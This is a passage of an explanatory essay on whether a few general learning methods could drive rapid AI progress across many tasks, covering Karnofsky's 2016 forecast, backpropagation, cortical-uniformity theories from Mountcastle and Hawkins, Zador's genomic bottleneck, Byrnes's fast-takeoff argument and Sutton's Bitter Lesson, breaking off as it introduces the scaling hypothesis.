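# Could a few general AI methods bring rapid progress on many intellectual tasks? The claim and its link to theories of the brain

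## What the claim says and how it divides

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many separate ideas the field still needs. Some expect machines to take over intellectual work piece by piece, through many specialised insights. Others think a few general methods could bring rapid progress on a very wide range of tasks. Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about whether the human brain consists of many purpose-built mechanisms or reuses a small set of learning procedures.

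Holden Karnofsky presented these expectations together in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He was then executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation that planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year.

### Karnofsky's forecast and the two expectations

Karnofsky wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three more detailed ways to qualify. AI could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or it could itself be the driving technology, for instance in surveillance or weapons. A system could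 therefore be transformative and still lack many human abilities. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, an estimate he called moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least a 10% chance by 2036.

Karnofsky gave little weight to expert surveys, because he thought the respondents had mostly answered off the cuff, or to trends in computing power, which he considered a poor guide to what AI can do. He relied instead on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not look especially long, many of its problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly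 required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky wrote that a longer and more varied list could have led him to a much lower probability, so his forecast depends directly on how many different advances AI needs. He acknowledged that this evidence was thin, since the three advisers were his friends and not a representative sample, and the list was unpublished.

Karnofsky distinguished "intellectual functions" from "underlying algorithms", which the word "ability" tends to blur, to ask how varied the necessary advances are. Intellectual functions are human activities under their everyday descriptions, such as studying physics or writing a memo. Underlying algorithms are the mechanical operations on raw data, such as light and sound, by which a brain or a machine carries out those activities. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's website, he matched the two terms to levels of description proposed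 by the vision scientist David Marr, the "computational" level (roughly, which problem a system solves) and the "algorithmic" level (the steps by which it solves it). A person can carry out an activity without knowing the steps. For example, nobody can write down the rules by which they recognise a friend's face.

Many of the people Karnofsky had spoken to assumed that different functions need different algorithms. For example, in a machine that does scientific research at the level of human experts, reading the existing literature, picking out important questions, designing experiments and writing clearly might each need a different algorithm and training procedure. If so, few or no breakthroughs would help with many functions at once. Others had the opposite intuition, that one process, applied with small modifications in many settings, could produce predictive models so different that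 an observer would take them for unrelated talents.

People who expect AI progress to come from many specialised insights usually think of the brain as having an extraordinarily complex and varied architecture, while those who expect it to come from a few general methods usually think of the brain as reusing a small set of algorithms. Karnofsky wrote that, in both cases, the view of AI and the view of the brain are correlated but not the same. He judged that the neuroscience and AI research of 2016 were compatible with either expectation and with a range of views in between.

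Karnofsky did think the recent evidence from AI had shifted. Most earlier progress had come from fairly specialised approaches, but deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, had advanced several fields within a few years. In the ImageNet contest, where programs label photographs, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On one standard test of speech transcription, the error rate fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. He considered it a "live possibility" that deep learning, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope and generality, would carry AI past human performance in enough domains to be transformative. The language models of the 2020s have since provided a test of that guess.

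### One learning rule, many computations

An artificial neural network is a program built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function f, so that its output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ).

The weights (w) store what the network has learned. The first layer receives the input, for example the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer gives the answer. The units in between are called "hidden" units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units tends to map similar inputs to similar outputs and has to rely on whatever coding the outside world supplies. This is a problem if, for example, the network should answer "yes" only when exactly one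 of two switches is on. "Both on" and "both off" are as different as two inputs can be, but both require the answer "no". No network of this simple kind can get all four combinations right without hidden units.

A learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes the weights. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) begins with the simplest one, "twiddling", which nudges a single weight and runs the network again. It keeps the change if the error has fallen, reverses it if not, and then moves to the next weight. A network with a million weights needs about a million runs to try each once. Nudging all the weights together does not help much, because one cannot tell from a single error score which nudges helped.

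Backpropagation avoids this. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights so as to shrink the gap between the actual output and the desired one. A cost function, C, measures the gap. Starting at the last layer and working back towards the first, the procedure calculates how much C would change if each weight changed slightly, a quantity written ∂C/∂w. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

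w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂C/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. One pass forward through the network and one pass back yield a correction for every weight, and for a given example the correction is no noisier in a large network than in a small one.

The formula is the same for any data, whether photographs or speech, and for any cost function. The computation that the network learns to perform on its inputs depends on the data, the cost function and the wiring, so one learning rule can produce many different computations.

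Researchers have seen this happen in small networks that learn to add "around the clock", so that on a twelve-hour dial 9 + 5 = 2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) on such sums and then examined how they worked. Although nobody had programmed any trigonometry into them, the networks had learned to turn each number into a rotation around a circle and combine the two rotations. On the twelve-hour dial, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

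Training can also produce solutions other than rotation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs one part of its input against another. At certain settings, the trained networks switched sharply from the rotation method, called the Clock, to a qualitatively different one, called the Pizza, and they often contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Quirke and Barez found a single network that used different algorithms for different digit positions in longer sums.

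These are small networks trained on a toy task, and they are not evidence about brains. They do show that the number of algorithms depends on the level of description. The networks share one learning rule, but training produces at least two different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies these circuits, which would bring the count back to one.

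### What the cortex might have in common

The same ambiguity came up in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (Marblestone and Karnofsky, 2016), which took place about three weeks before Karnofsky published his post. Marblestone worked in a neurobiology group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and advised Open Philanthropy on science. Karnofsky asked him if it was still an open question whether the brain does most of its important cognitive work with a small number of basic algorithms. Marblestone agreed that it was open, and "definitely not a crazy idea", but he said the answer depended on what "algorithm" and "small" mean.

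Most of the argument about "algorithm" concerns the neocortex, or cortex for short: the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, mostly six layers of cells deep, which is involved in perception, language, planning and movement. It makes up about 75% of the human brain by the estimate that the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins gives in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *The Thousand Brains Theory of Intelligence*. Anatomists divide it into areas, each with its own typical inputs and outputs, such as the primary visual cortex. Marblestone distinguished three things that all these areas might share:

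- A common computation. Every area processes its data in the same way in real time, and only the data differ.
- A common learning rule. Experience and training signals shape the circuits in similar ways everywhere, but the finished circuits may do quite different things, as in the artificial networks above.
- A common communication interface. The areas exchange signals in a shared format, while the circuitry, the learning rules and the computations may all be specialised.

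He listed them from least to most plausible, in his view, starting with the most striking claim, that the whole cortex runs one computation, and ending with a shared interface. A shared interface hardly supports the idea of a few general algorithms, since areas that work in entirely different ways could still exchange signals in one format.

Marblestone pointed out that the brain has many parts besides the cortex. The basal ganglia seem heavily involved in decisions and in learning from reward, the thalamus in routing information over long distances, and the hippocampus in memory and navigation. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, these parts would still need explaining. He would still count 20 or 30 fundamental processes as "small", because neuroscientists could realistically hope to understand that many and use them in developing AI.

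If AI researchers had to discover a counterpart to each of the twenty or thirty processes separately, even a brain that is simple in Marblestone's sense would imply a long research programme. One to three general methods would be enough only if they could generate most of the other processes through learning, or if AI could do without those processes.

Marblestone's own work in those years partly supported both views. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, had argued for a diverse set of reusable building blocks rather than a single repeated computation. Two years later, in the essay with Wayne and Kording, he proposed that the brain combines powerful, fairly generic learning with many different cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops. An area that recognises faces might start with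 a crude built-in target, two dots above a line, and later train on signals about social reward. On this hypothesis, the learning is general, but much of what makes it useful is specific and comes from evolution.

Nobody could settle the matter in 2016 because, as Marblestone told Karnofsky, there was no detailed wiring map across cortical areas. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him in December 2025 about a universal learning algorithm in the cortex, Marblestone still answered, "we don't know" (*AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*).

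### Four claims in one

The idea that a few general methods could bring rapid progress on many tasks contains at least four claims, any of which could be true while others are false.

- Existence: there are learning or search procedures that work on many tasks with little design for each one.
- Sufficiency: a few such procedures are enough for most intellectual tasks.
- Speed: these procedures bring progress that is fast and that comes on many tasks at the same time.
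- The brain: the brain works in a similar way, and this supports the other claims.

The results that Karnofsky cited in 2016 mainly support existence. One was a system that reached human-like scores on many Atari video games without tuning for each game. Karnofsky noted that its developers had trained a separate copy on every game. The learning procedure was general, but no single trained network could play them all. Sufficiency is a much stronger claim, because a method can be useful in a hundred fields and still fail at something that most intellectual work requires. Karnofsky's understanding was that symbolic and logical reasoning, for example, had proved hard to integrate into deep learning.

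Even if a few general methods were enough in principle for many intellectual tasks, progress might not be rapid. Each new field could still need years of collecting data, building hardware and adapting the system, so progress would come to one profession after another. Progress could also be rapid without general methods, if enough well-funded teams solved enough specialised problems in parallel.

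The argument from the brain combines a factual claim with an inference about AI, and either could be wrong. Marblestone and colleagues observe that many of the major advances in training neural networks came from the mathematics of optimisation and have little obvious connection to neuroscience, so AI could have general methods even if the brain turned out to be a patchwork. Conversely, the cortex might use one learning rule everywhere but work as well as it does only because evolution supplied the right cost functions. Engineers who copied the rule would then still have to find suitable cost functions.

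The debate has four main positions. Followers of the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle and of Hawkins hold that the brain learns with a few general algorithms and that AI can do the same. A second camp, influenced by *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, argues from the record of AI that general methods are enough when given sufficient computing power. Gary Marcus and many evolutionary psychologists hold that intelligence needs many specialised mechanisms, whether evolution or an engineer provides them. Some learning theorists reject the terms of the dispute. They argue that every learner succeeds only where its built-in assumptions fit the problem, so no learner is strictly general.

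## The view that the brain learns with a few general algorithms

The idea that the whole cortex does one kind of work goes back to Vernon Mountcastle (1918–2015), a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In a 1978 essay in *The Mindful Brain*, he proposed that the small circuits of the neocortex process signals in a qualitatively similar way in every region. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*). On this view, the visual cortex is visual because its input comes from the eyes, and the motor cortex is motor because its output goes to the muscles. Learning how the local circuit works in one region would therefore teach us something about all the others.

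### Mountcastle's columns

Mountcastle's reasoning began with recordings he made in the 1950s, when he lowered fine electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch. In *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex*, Mountcastle (1988) described what he and others had found. When the electrode went straight down from the surface, the neurons in each successive layer had similar properties, such as responding to the same area of skin and the same kind of touch. When it moved sideways, it passed through blocks of similar neurons, 200 to 500 micrometres across, with sharp changes between blocks. Mountcastle called these vertical blocks columns. By 1988, researchers had reported them in sensory, motor and association areas and in a variety of mammals.

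Evidence from embryonic development supported the same conclusion. Neurons that originate in one small patch of embryonic tissue migrate outwards and stack up in a cylinder, 30 to 60 micrometres wide, that runs through the full depth of the cortex. Mountcastle suggested that these cylinders might be the smallest working units of the adult cortex. If so, the cortex grows by repeating one small structure many times.

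Mountcastle thought that circuits resemble one another within a single major structure, such as the neocortex, but differ between structures, so he was not describing one algorithm for the whole brain. He also said that his idea had nothing to do with the "equipotentiality" of the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had argued that one part of the cortex can largely take over the work of another. Columns in distant areas work together in what Mountcastle called distributed systems, and he left open how far perception belongs to the activity of a whole system rather than to any one place in it.

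Ten years after proposing a shared operation, Mountcastle wrote that nobody could define precisely what any small area of the cortex does with its input. He also left open whether the operation differs between columns in different areas. Even the four neighbouring areas of the primary touch cortex might process their inputs differently. He had inferred similar function from similar structure, and anatomists still dispute how similar the structure is.

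### Hawkins and the thousand brains

The word "algorithm" came from Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm before founding the brain-research company Numenta. In his book *On Intelligence* (2004), he called Mountcastle's essay the Rosetta stone of neuroscience and wrote that Mountcastle had found a common algorithm in all regions of the cortex. The website Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle wrote only of similar "processing". The difference matters because two circuits can process signals in broadly similar ways without carrying out the same sequence of steps.

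*How uniform is the neocortex?*, a 2020 essay, quotes Hawkins's argument at length. He argues that the genes specify how the areas connect to one another and to the rest of the nervous system, and that these connections vary with function and species. He holds that the tissue itself does the same thing everywhere, so the brain uses the same process to see and to hear. This is the boldest of the possibilities Marblestone described to Karnofsky, namely that the areas share a computation as well as a learning rule.

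In 2004 Hawkins thought that the common process was learning the world's nested structure and using it to predict what comes next. For example, letters form syllables and syllables form words, and lines form noses and noses form faces. He pictured the cortex as a hierarchy that mirrors this nesting, with small-scale patterns stored near the bottom and large-scale ones near the top. A related theory, predictive coding, adds that every level sends predictions to the level below and adjusts them when they conflict with the data coming up. *How uniform is the neocortex?* mentions physiological support for predictive coding in the visual and auditory cortex, though its author was unsure how strong the evidence was overall.

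Hawkins later came to think that a single column does far more than a small step in a hierarchy. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Hawkins (2017) argued that the brain must predict in detail what a hand will feel, because someone who runs a hand along a lectern will notice even a slight dip that should not be there. To make such a prediction, the brain needs to know where on the object the hand is, so Hawkins concluded that every column must represent this location as well as the sensation.

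Suppose that someone explores a coffee mug in the dark with one fingertip. According to the theory, a column that receives input from that fingertip works roughly as follows:

1. The finger touches a smooth, curved surface, and the sensation reaches the column, mostly in its fourth layer.
2. Cells in the sixth layer represent where on the mug the finger is. The column stores the sensation together with this location. The coordinates belong to the mug and not to the person's body, so the stored model still fits if the mug turns. Hawkins calls such a coordinate system a reference frame.
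3. The finger moves. The column uses the movement to work out the new location, and can then predict what the finger should feel there.
4. The next sensation supports some possible objects and counts against others. A smooth curve fits a mug, a glass or a bottle, but a handle a few centimetres away leaves only the mug.
5. Columns connected to other fingers, or to the eyes, go through the same steps. They exchange their candidates through sideways connections until they agree on one object.

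Hawkins proposed that the sixth layer tracks location in the same way as grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal walks around and so help it track its position. Grid cells are found in the entorhinal cortex, a region beside the hippocampus. He saw a hint of this in the connections between layers. Only about 10% of the synapses (the contacts between neurons) on cells in the fourth layer carry signals from the senses or from other regions. About half carry signals from the sixth layer, so a theory of the column needs to account for them.

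In this account, a column learns complete objects by itself, even though it senses only a small patch at a time. Many columns therefore hold their own models of the same object, such as a mug, which is why Hawkins named the theory "thousand brains".

Numenta also proposed how single neurons make predictions. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, has between 5,000 and 30,000 excitatory synapses, but typically no more than 10% can make it fire. Hawkins thinks that most of the others recognise situations in which the cell is likely to fire soon. When about 15 neighbouring synapses become active at nearly the same time, they bring the cell closer to firing without setting it off. If the expected input then arrives, the cell fires slightly before its neighbours and stops them from firing. One neuron could learn hundreds of such situations.

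A common algorithm would be general but not simple. Hawkins counts about twelve layers or types of excitatory cell in a column, at least two routes in and two routes back, and a separate network of inhibitory cells that is just as complex. He expects the column's function to be complicated too. He also acknowledges that the cortex is not perfectly consistent, and says that Numenta chose to focus on what cortical regions have in common.

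### What the Thousand Brains Project's software can do

Hawkins has always said that understanding the brain is the fastest route to truly intelligent machines. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a plan to build them from "learning modules", software counterparts of the cortical column. Each module could model objects through any sense and at any level of abstraction. The first such program is Monty, named after Mountcastle. Its developers call it a simple, first-generation implementation.

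*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), by Leadholm, Clay and colleagues including Hawkins, describes the first quantitative test of Monty. Monty had to recognise household objects and work out which way they were turned. It looks at an object through a small window, for example 64 by 64 pixels, and reports only the location of the point at the centre, the orientation of the surface there, and extra features such as colour. It then moves the window, like an eye scanning the object or a finger following its surface.

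A learning module's model of an object is a set of points, each with a location, a surface orientation and other features. To place a new observation in the model, the module has to know how far it has moved in the object's own coordinates. If v is the sensor's movement and R is the object's rotation, then

x(new) = x(old) + R⁻¹v,

where x is the location on the object and R⁻¹ undoes the rotation. For example, if a mug lies on its side, a sensor that moves horizontally across the table may be travelling from the base of the mug to its rim.

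When Monty has to recognise an object, it isn't given the object's identity or rotation. It therefore keeps many hypotheses, each with an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. After every movement, it updates the location in each hypothesis still in contention, looks up what the stored model contains nearby, and raises or lowers the score depending on how well the new observation fits. It stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin or it runs out of steps.

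In most of the experiments, Monty learned each object from 14 viewing angles. It could then recognise objects in rotations it had never encountered, because it calculates possible rotations from what it senses instead of choosing from a stored list. It also detected symmetry without being trained to. If several rotations of an object stay equally likely however much Monty explores, it treats them as looking the same. When several modules shared their hypotheses, a process Leadholm and colleagues call voting, they recognised objects faster.

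Monty learns without backpropagation, by linking a feature to a location as soon as it observes them together. This is a very simple form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active at the same time. Each observation changes only a small part of one model, whereas a standard neural network that trains on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues report that Monty learns quickly and continually, with little computation, and compares favourably with current deep-learning systems in these respects.

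The experiments give the theory some support as engineering, but within narrow limits. During training, the researchers told Monty what each object was and how it was turned. They also chose a three-dimensional coordinate system and a scoring rule that counts the wrong surface orientation against a hypothesis, but not the wrong colour. These assumptions work well for mugs and bowls, but the theory holds that the cortex also uses reference frames for abstract subjects such as mathematics and society. Results with household objects do not show whether the same design would work there. Leadholm and colleagues also did not aim to copy the biology in detail, so Monty's success does not establish that real columns operate this way.

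### How the idea reached AI researchers

AI researchers had their own reasons to welcome a single algorithm. According to The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence*, which excerpts a 2013 *Wired* profile of the computer scientist Andrew Ng, the alternative had looked daunting. Ng said the prevailing opinion in the early days of AI was that intelligence came from thousands of simple agents working together, which Marvin Minsky of MIT called "The Society of Mind". On this view, engineers would have to build a module for language, another for speech, and so on, and then combine them.

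According to *Wired*, Ng had given up on human-like AI as a student and, as a professor, discouraged his students from pursuing it. He changed his mind after he came across the "one algorithm" hypothesis, which Hawkins had popularised. Experiments in which the hearing part of a young animal's brain learned to handle sight helped persuade him. He later helped found Google Brain, one of the groups that brought deep learning into wide use. Hawkins led him to expect that one algorithm could do many jobs, but Ng used backpropagation, which Hawkins does not think the cortex uses.

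Jacob Cannell developed the idea into a general account of the mind in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He contrasted it with "evolved modularity", the view that evolution designed many separate mental mechanisms. In Cannell's account, evolution provides the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and people learn all their other significant mental abilities. He compared the brain to hardware and the mind to the software that accumulates on it. On this view, to reproduce an adult mind, an engineer would need to design only the learning system, which is much smaller than the mind it produces.

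Deep learning's successes in turn made some people more confident that the brain uses a few general learning algorithms. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, which was inspired by Cannell's essay, describes one such change of mind. Before learning of these successes, its author thought that different kinds of human intuition most likely relied on quite different and perhaps very complicated processes. The success at Go was especially surprising, because judging a position depends on long-range strategy and the judgement can change completely when a single stone moves. Without calculating any moves ahead, AlphaGo Zero's neural network could play almost as well as the earlier AlphaGo system that had beaten the European champion 5–0. *How uniform is the neocortex?* concludes that general learning algorithms exist and that the cortex is therefore more likely to use one.

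The same essay offers an alternative explanation of why the cortex is so adaptable. Stem cells all start out alike and then turn into muscle, skin or nerve in response to local signals, following programs already in their genes. Cortical areas might likewise start out alike and switch on one built-in program when they receive visual signals and another when they receive sounds. Such a cortex would seem to use a general learning algorithm if an experimenter swapped its inputs. But it would have no built-in program for Go, so the ability to learn games and skills that evolution could not have prepared the brain for is better evidence of general learning.

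### How much the genome can specify

Another argument for general learning starts from the size of the genome. *A Critique of Pure Learning*, a 2019 essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, gives the figures. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits of information, and the whole genome carries at most 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes.

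The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. To specify a synapse completely, the genome would have to name the neuron at the other end. Picking out one neuron from 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full wiring list would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The calculation exaggerates somewhat, because most neurons connect to others nearby and a shorter address would do. But even at a single bit per synapse, the list would be about 17,000 times too long, and the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

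The genome therefore cannot specify the brain's connections one by one. People who believe in a few general algorithms infer that it instead encodes a learning procedure, which takes up far less space, and that experience determines the connections. Similarly, the instructions for training an artificial neural network are short, and almost all the information in its trained weights comes from the data.

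Zador accepts the arithmetic but draws a different conclusion. The genome can contain rules for wiring, and a short rule can produce a very large structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size. Zador points out that much animal behaviour needs little learning. A spider can hunt as soon as it hatches, and a colt walks within hours of birth. He argues that animals are born with highly structured brains, which is also why they learn so quickly. Evolution has in effect done much of the training, and each generation inherits a compressed version of the result. He calls the genome's limit on what one generation can pass to the next the "genomic bottleneck".

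Zador's group has since tried the idea in artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, from 2024, Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network as a stand-in for the genome. Given labels for two neurons in a larger network, it produced the strength of the connection between them. This method compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. On harder tasks, the compressed description also captured features of the circuit that helped the networks learn new problems.

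Zador's reply greatly weakens the argument as evidence that the brain uses a few algorithms. A long novel takes up about a megabyte as plain text, so the genome's 750 megabytes could hold a great many specialised instructions, even if only a small part of the genome concerns the brain. The arithmetic does favour repetition, because describing one circuit and then making millions of copies takes little information. This fits Mountcastle's columns well, but it is equally compatible with a column that contains a good deal of innate structure, or with dozens of different circuits that each repeat many times.

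### One learning rule with many built-in goals

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording propose that the brain combines a general learning method with a lot of innate structure. They suggest that the method resembles backpropagation and that many built-in cost functions guide it. In their proposal, the brain's architecture also already suits the problems an animal faces, with specialised systems for functions such as memory, attention and routing information.

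A cost function can be much shorter than a description of the ability it produces. One of their examples is how infants come to recognise hands, which vary so much in shape and position that a built-in picture of a hand would be of little use. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman had proposed in 2012 that infants start with a simpler cue: something moves up to an object and the object then starts to move. The thing that caused the movement is usually a hand. The genome needs to specify only this cue, because the visual system can treat such events as examples of hands, learn from them by ordinary means what hands look like, and then use the hands it sees to work out where people are looking.

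Under this theory, the brain's design is more complicated than in Cannell's version. If the brain needs hundreds of well-chosen cost functions to learn what it does from limited experience, then most of what evolution discovered is in those functions, not in the learning rule. Engineers who lack those functions might need a substitute, such as far more data.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera who studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), draws the line between the general and the specific differently. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 2022 essay series, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes thinks it learns "from scratch", meaning that its output is useless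 to the animal until it has had some experience. The genome still determines its learning algorithms and large-scale wiring, so it is not a blank slate.

The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Byrnes thinks these contain many specific evolved circuits for hunger, pain, fear and the beginnings of social feeling. These circuits hold little information about the world, but they send the Learning Subsystem signals that indicate what is good or bad for the animal. Parts of the Learning Subsystem learn to predict these signals. For example, when a ball hits a child in the face, the brainstem produces a flinch without any learning. After a few such hits, the child flinches at the sight of the ball, because a learned circuit now predicts the brainstem's response.

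Byrnes and Marblestone agree that evolution gave the brain goals as well as learning rules, but they disagree about how much the goals matter for learning. Marblestone and his co-authors think built-in cost functions do much to make learning efficient, so a machine without good equivalents might learn poorly. Byrnes thinks the steering circuits mostly determine what a person wants, while the ability to understand the world comes from the learning algorithm. On his view, a machine could be very capable with drives quite unlike human ones. Gary Marcus disputes that a single learning algorithm could be enough, because he thinks the cortex needs many different computations. Byrnes has answered him at length.

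### Byrnes's "simple core" and the speed of progress

If a small set of algorithms accounts for human intelligence, AI could in principle advance very suddenly once somebody finds those algorithms. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that this is likely. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that the human cortex contains it, and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots, do not.

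Byrnes's main evidence is what one brain design has achieved. The design fits into a small genome and has changed little since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which is straightforwardly connected to survival on the African savannah. Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, that run a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, including Hawkins's. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build a machine that could do whatever the cortex does, but existing simulations are toy models with no modern practical use. He concludes that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be found.

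Byrnes illustrates the difference with a new kind of remote-controlled robot. Economists tend to expect people to develop software for it, and many AI researchers expect future AI systems to do that work. Byrnes thinks nobody will need to do it. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within a few hours using the brain they already have, and a machine with the same kind of algorithm could do so too. On this view, progress would come to many fields at once because a single system could enter each of them without engineers adapting it.

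Byrnes makes several unusually specific guesses about what would follow:

- Training a system of human ability would take about one consumer graphics card, or roughly a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. On the estimate he cites for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, that would be about 2 × 10²².
- Once the new approach was doing anything that looked clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would take 0 to 30 person-years of further research.
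- The same transition would take between zero and two years of calendar time, and a single training run might be enough.

He thinks the new approach is "probably 5 to 25 years" away and expects very fast progress once it is discovered.

Byrnes's second guess depends on how he thinks language models differ from brains. LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but, in his view, naturally limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Developers could also give a brain-like system more artificial neurons, run it faster or make many copies. In a note from July 2026, he added that the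 long series of improvements behind language models is a poor guide to brain-like AI, because much of it came from their reliance on huge amounts of data and computation.

The cortex is stronger evidence that a general learner exists than it is for these figures. People can learn many trades with one kind of brain, but that does not show how many engineering steps lie between a first crude imitation and a good one. Byrnes also assumes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, and says he will not argue for this in the essay. If he is wrong, the missing core may be unnecessary, or developers may already be approaching it by another route.

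In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter questions whether a simple core algorithm implies a sudden jump in AI capability. The commenter estimates that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet getting from that core to present systems took many years of research. An early brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient, so developers would first run it on large computer clusters, combine it with language models and let it imitate human work wherever that helped. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

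The reply also estimates that taking AlphaZero from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would require 30 to 300 times as much computation, if developers adapted the program properly to each level. Long before AlphaZero, programmers had used human games and rules of thumb to build fairly strong chess and Go programs, which took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

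## The view that general methods and computing power are enough

Chess and Go are also the first examples in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues for general methods without relying on a theory of the brain. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that take advantage of growing computing power are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. If he is right, AI researchers need methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper, and they do not need to know whether the cortex runs one algorithm or many.

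### The Bitter Lesson

Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. A search program plays out possible moves, the replies to them and further replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player had 30 legal moves at every turn, there would be 900 positions two moves ahead and 810,000 four moves ahead. A faster computer can examine more positions, so it can look further ahead without any added knowledge of chess. According to Sutton, many researchers were dismayed and objected that people do not play chess this way.

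Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and Sutton writes that this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search on a large scale. Learning also mattered, because a program that plays against itself can learn a value function, an estimate of how likely a position is to lead to a win, and more computation lets it learn from more games.

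His other examples come from perception. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later continued in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers had programmed systems to look for edges, simple solid shapes or other hand-designed features, but neural networks replaced all of these systems.

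Sutton generalises from these cases in four steps:

1. AI researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

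He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A research project usually ends too soon to benefit, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed and try to improve their methods by adding what they know about the subject. This tends to make the methods more complicated and less able to use extra computation later.

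Sutton also concludes that researchers should build into AI systems only "meta-methods" that can discover ideas such as those of space, objects and other agents. His reason is that he considers the contents of minds, including these ideas, to be endlessly complex because the world is.

The historical cases support the claim that general methods eventually did better than specialised ones on the same task. They give less support to the idea that existing general methods are enough for most intellectual work. Sutton supports that idea with his further claim that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation.

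### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis, a more specific version of this claim, is that a general-purpose network will acquire more and more abilities as developers give it more parameters (weights), data and computation, without a new idea for each ability. Most of the quantitative evidence comes from language models. Developers first "pretrain" such a model by making it predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

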